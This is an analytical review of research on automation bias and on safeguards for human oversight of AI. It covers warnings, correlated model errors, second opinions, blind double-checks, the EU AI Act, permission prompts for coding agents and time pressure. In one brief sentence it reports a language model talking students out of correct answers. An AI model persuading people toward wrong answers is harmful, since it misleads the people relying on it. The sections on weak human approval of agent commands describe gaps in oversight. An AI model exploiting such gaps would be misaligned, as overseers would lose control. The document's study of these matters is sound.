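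The table shows the results for LSAT questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The d′ values follow from the two acceptance rates, as in the earlier examples.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

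Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have led people to follow less of the right advice, though those changes were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62.

That is surprising, because the disclaimer was identical on every answer and so could not have shown people which ones were wrong. It may have prompted some people to check the reasoning. But Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times, for three measures and four ways of scoring reliance, without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence. None of the measures significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

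The jar task shows more clearly how an intervention can reduce reliance without improving discrimination. People who received implicit answers had to finish the calculation to learn the model's estimate, and many evidently didn't bother. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they followed 67% of the helpful advice and 57% of the unhelpful advice, compared with 91% and 85% in the control group. Their d′ was 0.26 and the control group's was 0.30, so they were less willing to use the advice but no better at judging when to use it. Highlighting instead made people less likely to adopt helpful estimates in full. The share who did so fell from 47% to 30%, though people still moved towards those estimates.

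People's confidence in their own answers was also a poor guide. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only in the group shown highlighting. People in that group also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and took longer to read it. The red words seem mainly to have lowered their opinion of the whole system.

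### Does it help to say that the machine makes mistakes?

The simplest way to communicate uncertainty is to tell people before they start that the machine can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this in three experiments where participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave a recommendation with each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, which all had the same mixture of colours. People could detect each error just by looking at the sample.

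In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the ten samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | Worked without AI |
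|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (told that 20% were wrong) | 13% | 29% | n/a |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | n/a |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments. In the third, which used the same general warning as the second, there was no significant difference in errors while people had the AI's help. Even with the warning, people made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had never seen the AI's recommendations.

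Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that a warning should emphasise the error rate rather than the accuracy rate. Students who heard that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20% of the ten samples, a rate between those of the other two groups. But they did not differ significantly from students who heard that 20% were wrong, so the evidence for preferring that wording is weak. Still, stating the error rate takes no extra effort, and there is no sign that it did harm.

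The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI classified correctly. But most people could classify nearly all of those samples without help, so ignoring the AI would have caused few errors. The same result on harder samples would be good evidence that the warnings helped people tell the AI's correct classifications from its incorrect ones.

General warnings have limited power because people can know quite precisely how often a machine fails and still follow it when it does. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who worked with the AI said they had noticed errors. Whether or not they had received the warning, they put its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 16.7%. They still misclassified about a third of the samples on which it was wrong. In the first experiment, the students given no accuracy information estimated the error rate most accurately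 but made the most errors.

A warning may still help after people stop using the AI. When the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of samples of the same kind, significantly more than the 6% misclassified by people who had never used it. Warned participants misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either group. The warning may have made them less likely to adopt the AI's mistaken rule as their own, but the experiment does not establish this.

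### When doubt leads to a better decision

Uncertainty is most useful when people can immediately examine the reason for it. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) presented an AI's verdict with a certainty score and let participants open the two documents it was based on. Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was certain or uncertain, right or wrong. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the documents made decisions more accurate.

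Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, which probably mattered. In an earlier experiment they describe, a language model's answers came with links to outside sources, and people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They also cite research in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. A hedge gives people a reason to look further, but they may not do so if the evidence is several clicks away. The interface should also show the machine's uncertainty by default, since participants in the face-matching experiments seldom requested the machine's similarity ratings.

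Uncertainty displays help people tell good advice from bad when they show more doubt in the cases where the machine is wrong. The pilots' updated display seems to have done this. A fixed disclaimer can't, because it is the same in every case, and highlighting based on word probabilities does it only loosely. People also need a source of information the machine lacks, such as a web search, the feel of the aircraft or a colleague to consult. Without such a source, a display can at best change how much people rely on the machine overall.

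The machine's confidence is least dependable on unfamiliar cases, so these need a separate safeguard. Software can use information such as the scanner model or the patient's age to check whether a case resembles those on which the designers calibrated the machine. If the case differs, the interface could display a notice that nobody has tested the machine on such cases and withhold the confidence score, since a high score would discourage the person from looking.

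## Are several aids or several people safer than one?

When a machine is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case, its confidence score doesn't reveal the error, but a second machine or a second person might catch it. This depends on the two making different mistakes, and similar machines tend to make the same ones. A second person also helps less than expected if each person leaves part of the checking to the other.

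### What a second aid adds

Suppose two aids each err in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If their errors are correlated, the share is larger:

both wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two aids have the same error rate p, both err in a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the aids always err together. When each aid errs in 5% of cases and the errors are independent, both err in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both err in 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6% of cases, about ten times as many, and the second aid errs in more than half of the cases where the first does.

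The correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that the aids are right. When two independent aids agree on a yes/no question, they are wrong about once in 360 times, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are wrong about once in 36. The correlated aids also disagree half as often, in 4.75% of cases instead of 9.5%, so users may think they are more reliable.

Aids err together when something they all depend on fails. Two programs that read the same blurred scan lack the same detail. Two models trained on the same images will both be weak on a disease that those images don't include, and similar training methods can teach them the same misleading shortcuts. Products from different companies may use the same base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Volcanic ash can stop all four of an aircraft's engines at once, which aviation engineers had not thought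 of when they considered such a failure practically impossible. Using different kinds of sensor removes one shared weakness, which is why nuclear warning systems look for confirmation from both satellites and radar.

### How alike are language models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

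Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In the first set, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy made a bigger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A buyer who chooses the two best models available may therefore get two with especially similar errors. The similarity can also be impossible to foresee. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer had no publicly stated connection, but gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

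These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. They still matter to a person comparing the two answers, because different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

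Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, although the weaker models would have lowered the vote's accuracy even without them. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time.

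### What a second opinion does to the person

Even a good second opinion helps only if it improves the decision of the person who reads it. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation on every review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the judgment of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers chose these peers so that they agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

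All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. With the peers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by about 12 points and underreliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the reviews, the rise in underreliance affected more decisions than the fall in overreliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. By these figures, the second opinions would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

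A disagreeing second opinion made participants doubt the AI whether it was right or wrong. For a typical participant and review, the researchers' regression implies that people accepted 87% of right recommendations and 79% of wrong ones without a second opinion. When one of the 77% peers disagreed, those rates fell to 67% and 55%. Participants got no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.33 without a second opinion and 0.32 with a disagreeing one.

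This may be partly because the second opinions were not very good. The reported rates of agreement imply that the three groups of peers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so one group was close to guessing and another did worse. Participants also seem to have worked too fast to weigh the two opinions. Half of them finished in 176 seconds or less, but the reviews were each 280 to 300 words long, so they would have had to read about 2,000 words a minute to finish them all. The results probably come from people who used agreement as a shortcut because they had not read the reviews.

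In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made no significant difference. But the opinions were actually the same human judgments, so the experiment tested only how people respond to being told that a second model agrees or disagrees, not what happens when a real second model repeats the first one's mistakes.

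A third experiment, with 336 people, offered the second opinion only on request. About a third of those who could ask did so at least once. Overreliance was 47% among the 31 people who asked for opinions from the peers most likely to agree with the AI, compared with 61% among similar people who did not have the option. Underreliance did not rise significantly. This is the most hopeful result of the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group who chose to ask, so it may partly reflect what kind of people they were. When the available peers usually disagreed with the AI, people who asked also became more likely to reject its right answers.

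In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five separate, simple AI models, each right on 35 of 50 cases. Participants answered first, then read each model's prediction and explanation, then answered again. Their decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one when they predicted people's incomes (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. In the third task, predicting reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

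The next table shows what people did when the majority of a three-model panel contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Switched to a right majority, panel unanimous / split | Switched to a wrong majority, panel unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 79% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 68% / 35% |

People were much more willing to switch when the panel was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. A single dissenting model reduced overreliance but also increased underreliance. Giving more weight to a unanimous panel is sensible when unanimous answers are more often right, as they were with five models. The danger is that people give the same weight to unanimity among models that make the same errors.

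Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested that danger with 240 participants, who decided whether used cars were overpriced with a recommendation from GPT-5.1. Some also saw two partial assessments by the same model, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. To make agreement uninformative, the researchers selected the cars so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

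Showing the partial assessments raised acceptance of right recommendations from 69.8% to 74.7%, and of wrong ones from 58.1% to 64.2%. Participants were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.3 in both conditions. Acceptance rose when the assessments agreed but changed little when they visibly disagreed. Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and in most situations it would carry some information. But an interface that presents several outputs of one model as separate assessments can lead people to make the same mistake. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing a single model's two most likely answers helped people when the model's answer was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong.

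### An AI that argues the other side

If people give too much weight to agreement, a designer can guarantee some disagreement by assigning an AI to object. This devil's advocate can also challenge an answer that the person and the machine agree on, which the face-matching software described earlier could not do.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI acting as devil's advocate with one that recommended an answer. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the underlying AI performed well or badly. This is to be expected, because an adviser assigned to object will do so whether or not the answer is wrong. People therefore have to judge the quality of its argument. Language models can make that hard, as when GPT-4.5 talked students out of correct answers.

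A devil's advocate can also support group members who already disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) gave groups a language model that played this role. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. But junior members described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the extra mental effort. These interview comments show that such a system may make dissent more comfortable, but they don't show that it improves decisions.

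### Two people watching one machine

Employers often put two people in charge of a safety-critical system, on the theory that one will notice what the other misses. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether crews are less prone to automation bias than individuals. In the experiment, detailed in Skitka's NASA report, 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone used the flight simulator and its fallible monitoring aid. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

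Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events on which the aid was silent, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Neither figure differed significantly between pairs and individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large would very probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

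The multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilots from watching closely, and the participants were students rather than trained crews. But two-person crews of real pilots also made these errors in a companion simulation at NASA, which shows that a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias. The simulation can't show whether a second pilot reduces the bias, because it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

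One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Having a partner can therefore make each person less attentive, which may cancel the benefit of adding a second observer.

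Researchers in Berlin have looked for the same effect in people who supervise automation. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. Some were solely responsible for the checks and others shared them with a partner. Two later experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also examined whether feedback on individual performance could counter social loafing.

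The case for individual feedback is that people can loaf most easily when nobody can tell who did the checking. A reliable machine makes this worse because problems are rare, so a person who stops checking may go unnoticed for months. Requiring a second signature does little to prevent loafing if the second person can see the first signature before signing.

### Checking separately and blind

In a separate, blind check, each person examines the case and records a conclusion without seeing the other's. The second checker can't copy the first, and the record shows what each concluded. Forensic laboratories use blind verification of fingerprints for this purpose, and the tiebreaker rule tested in *Beyond AI advice* also depends on separate judgments.

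Two checkers who can't see each other's judgments still share a source of error if both see the machine's recommendation. Suppose a machine errs in 500 of 10,000 cases, and its recommendation takes effect only if every checker approves it. A person who sees the recommendation accepts 60% of the wrong ones. A person who judges without seeing it reaches the same wrong answer in 20% of those cases. If the two people's errors are otherwise independent, the results are as follows.

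| Arrangement | Machine errors that take effect (of 500) |
|---|---|
| One checker, who sees the recommendation | 300 |
| Two checkers; the second approves whatever the first approved | 300 |
| Two separate checkers; both see the recommendation | 180 |
| Two separate checkers; only one sees the recommendation | 60 |
| Two separate checkers; neither sees the recommendation | 20 |

Separating the checkers from each other prevents 120 errors in this example, and hiding the recommendation from one of them prevents another 120. The second benefit could be much smaller, though, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as the machine. If the checker who works without the recommendation reaches the machine's wrong answer half the time instead of a fifth of the time, 150 errors take effect, not many fewer than when both checkers see the recommendation.

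Under blind checking, people are still tempted to loaf because each knows that somebody else will look at the case. But loafing is easier to detect, because a supervisor can compare each person's recorded answers with actual outcomes or add test cases with known answers.

### Two people in the EU's AI Act

European law uses both a warning about automation bias and a requirement for a second person. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names.

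Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The Act places this duty on the provider, which develops the system, but the bias appears in what the Act calls the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer chooses the overseers and, in most workplaces, sets their workload. It must assign people with the necessary competence, but the awareness duty does not extend to it. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator would have to show that an overseer relied too much on the machine, and for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been.

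Awareness is also a modest goal, since the training and warnings described earlier only partly protected people. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards written to support the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would give providers and deployers more specific guidance.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This takes extra labour and means some correct identifications may be missed, but it is meant to guard against wrong matches, which can lead police to stop or arrest the wrong person.

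The word "separately" should rule out a second person who only countersigns. But the paragraph does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, or either person to judge before seeing the system's match. Two officers could comply by each looking at the same proposed face and confidence score. A deployer that wanted more independence could show each officer several similar faces without marking the one the system chose.

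The two-person rule also has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are among the main uses of remote biometric identification, so the rule's protection will depend heavily on how often legislators invoke the exception. The rule is also not yet in force for these systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and the new date for this category is 2 December 2027.

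## Does deliberate friction keep working in daily use?

A second checker is expensive, so designers often try to slow the first person down instead. This friction costs little to add and can change behaviour a great deal. In one hospital trial, clinicians dropped a dangerous drug combination about four times as often when the software blocked the order as when a pharmacist telephoned about it. But the block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. Friction seems to work least well where people encounter it most often. Users of one AI coding tool approve 97% of its requests for permission, and in a test most people approved a clearly dangerous one.

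### Delays, confirmations and hard stops

Making people wait before they act gives them time to think but no particular reason to do so. The evidence for delays comes mostly from experiments, such as the 30-second wait in the nutrition study.

In a confirmation, a person approves an action or acknowledges a warning, usually with one click. Many hospital alerts about interacting drugs work this way. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert for patients taking anti-inflammatory painkillers with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The alert required a response because earlier systems had only modest results, as prescribers seldom responded to them.

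Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. Some designs fall between a confirmation and a hard stop. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors needed a password to override certain alerts. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses the term "nearly hard stop" for a block that clinicians can lift only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

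### The warfarin trial

Patients on warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. In a second trial published in 2010, Strom's team tested a nearly hard stop for this combination at two Pennsylvania hospitals. They randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, into two groups.

HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the procedure. When a clinician in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, a pop-up window said that the system could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by calling the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber, as was the hospitals' usual practice.

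The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the first group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group.

The university's ethics board had rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm. The board stopped the trial after six months, about a month early, because four patients in the first group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the patients came to harm.

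The difference between the groups probably overstates the benefit. Some patients need both drugs, and about 300 a year at these hospitals receive them. Giving up on a necessary order still counted as a success. The 10-minute limit may also have favoured the pop-up, which appeared immediately, over a telephone call that could come later.

Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of the 194 alerts, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. It was worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have done harm as serious as a delay. The trial doesn't show whether that was the case, because it measured prescribing rather than bleeding.

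Research on alerts often has this gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing, even though clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. But fewer than a dozen of the studies measured what happened to patients, and most fell short of the review's quality criteria. Bell and colleagues count the warfarin trial among those that improved prescribing, although an ethics board stopped it for safety reasons.

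The trial also gives little evidence of how long such a block stays effective. Its 194 alerts went to roughly 990 clinicians over six months, about one alert for every five people, so most never saw one and few could have grown used to it. A TechTarget article on the review by Powers and colleagues mentions a study in which the researchers thought clinicians had accepted hard stops probably because they were infrequent.

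### When rejecting the machine takes more work

In the warfarin trial, the alert was the machine's advice, and only clinicians who rejected it faced extra work, so the friction made them follow the machine more often. A designer trying to prevent overreliance needs to put the extra work on accepting advice, but ordinary workflows often put it on rejection without anyone intending it as a safeguard.

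*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. The results come from the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

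In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type a value marked fewer figures incorrect, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The abstract of the published version reports that they accepted more wrong figures but not that they rejected fewer right ones, which makes the requirement look more harmful than it was.

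The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's figures without making them worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. It may have improved some judgments, since a person who searches the table for a better value may find that the AI's figure was right. But people employed to catch the AI's errors would still catch fewer of them.

A simple model shows why it matters which answer takes more work. Let p be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and M is the loss from rejecting a right one. If accepting takes extra effort a and rejecting takes extra effort r, a person who weighs all of these will reject the recommendation when

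p > (M + r − a) / (L + M)

Suppose a person would spend up to 60 seconds to avoid either accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. Without friction, they reject a recommendation if they think it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes 30 extra seconds, they reject only if they think the chance that it is wrong is above 75%. If accepting takes the extra 30 seconds instead, that threshold falls to 25%. If both take 30 extra seconds, it returns to 50%.

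In this model, friction changes only how readily people accept advice. It would improve discrimination only if people used the extra time to examine the case, which would change p. Adding equal work to both answers gives people that time without favouring either.

For prison officials who use RisCanvi, disagreeing with its estimate takes more work than accepting it, because only a change needs a second person's approval. Requiring a written reason only for disagreement would have a similar effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI's figures are right and another correct those the first group rejects, so that people don't create more work for themselves by reporting an error.

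In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because most people didn't expect to win it. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were more sceptical caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of the right ones. The researchers caution that the task was short, and that having to type corrections might discourage people more in a longer one.

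### Habituation

People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect called habituation. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests has learned that approval is nearly always the right answer, so reading the next request seems a waste of time. If a prompt appears before every action, its appearance also doesn't help the person tell which actions are dangerous. Habituation can spread from trivial warnings to serious ones. Nasuhara and colleagues note that large numbers of drug alerts can lead clinicians to override important alerts along with unimportant ones.

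Many programmers now see such prompts in their daily work with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks many approve by reflex, although careful users would also approve most requests if nearly every command were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

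People check individual steps less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, and gives an approval rate of 93%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The difference may partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who distrust it are likely to stop early.

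Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users in the same study also interrupt the agent more often, particularly when something seems unusual. This suggests that they still pay attention, but they appear to supervise the agent generally instead of approving every step. The usage figures can't show whether they catch more errors that way, because nobody recorded which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

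Anthropic tested that more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers did not know the study was measuring their response to it, and approving it did no damage. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

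The decline is consistent with habituation, but habituation can't explain the whole problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. Programmers may be more careful with their own files than the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from those who saw fewer.

If ordinary users are no more alert than these testers, their approval is very weak evidence that a command was safe. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 8.9 in every 10,000 approved commands would then be dangerous, so learning that a user had approved a command would lower an auditor's estimate of its risk by only about a tenth.

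### Friction only for risky cases

Selective friction interrupts people only when an action is risky or the machine's answer is doubtful. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A filter flags nine of these and 2% of the safe commands, and people see prompts only for flagged commands. The last row of the table assumes that people refuse 5% of dangerous commands when prompts are constant, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, and 17% when prompts are rare, as the testers did early on.

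| | Prompt for every command | Prompt only for flagged commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 209 |
| Dangerous commands that trigger a prompt | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts for each dangerous command | 1,000 | 23 |
| Dangerous commands refused | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Selective prompting stops three times as many dangerous commands with about 2% of the prompts, even though one dangerous command never triggers a prompt. But people would still approve more than seven of the nine that do, so making prompts rarer would not be enough by itself. Flagged commands may need stronger friction than a click, such as a block that only a second person can lift.

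In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing routine permission requests, on several of its subscription plans, with an automated check on each action an agent takes. The check blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, or 89.0%. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so keeping the human approvals as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

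These are the developer's own results for a product it sells. The comparison did not measure how many safe commands the check would block, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study also doesn't show whether people read requests more carefully once they become rare, which is the main assumption behind selective friction. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on.

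Designers also have to choose what should trigger the friction. A trigger based on the machine's confidence will miss its confident errors. The possible consequences of an action are often easier to identify. Deleting a database, for example, is hard to undo however confident the machine is. A rule based on consequences will interrupt people for some good decisions, but it doesn't depend on the machine detecting its own errors.

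Even well-chosen friction needs a quick way to handle exceptions. Strom considered the warfarin combination one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter, so the alert was selective. It still delayed necessary treatment, perhaps because the software accepted only one reason for prescribing both drugs, and clinicians with any other reason had to telephone. After the trial, the two hospitals had a system in which a pharmacist calls the prescriber when both drugs are ordered. In the trial, such calls stopped far fewer orders within 10 minutes than the block did, but they let the prescriber explain why the patient needs both drugs.

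## What do time pressure, workload and rare errors do to these safeguards?

These safeguards depend on working conditions that experiments seldom reproduce. A pharmacist's call, for example, can prevent a mistake only if the pharmacist has time to make it and the prescriber has time to listen. In one experiment with timers, people who judged each case before seeing the machine's advice followed bad advice less often than people who saw it immediately, but they took a third longer per case and were no more accurate. There is less evidence on rare errors, because researchers usually make the machine fail much more often than a hospital would tolerate.

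### Deadlines

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how a deadline affects experts who have no safeguard. Twenty-eight pathology staff, almost all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI model, about half of which were highly accurate. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

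The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Hurried pathologists with the AI did slightly better than unhurried ones without it. But in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, about 7%, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. These errors were equally common with and without the countdown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

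The countdown did increase average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its prediction) to 1 (adopting it), a statistically significant change. The 38 mistaken estimates were also further from the truth under the countdown, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but this is only suggestive because there were just 19 estimates in each group. The 7% figure is also hard to interpret. It understates the danger of a wrong prediction because it includes images on which the AI was right, but some of the changes may just reflect people's inconsistency when they estimate the same image twice.

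Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested a judge-first procedure under time pressure. Their 316 online participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens based on their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw two timers, one for the 20-minute session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. They could still answer after the second timer ran out.

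| | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per case, without and with timers | Followed wrong or inferior advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | n/a |
| Concurrent advice | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Judge first | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Without timers, the two ways of presenting advice gave similar results. With timers, people who judged first followed significantly less of the bad advice, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. They must have either used less of the good advice as well or replaced the AI's errors with their own.

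People who judged first also got through less work. At these speeds, a person would finish about 22 cases in 20 minutes, compared with about 29 with concurrent advice. That may be acceptable in a laboratory that can finish the rest tomorrow, but in an emergency department the safeguard would leave about seven more patients waiting.

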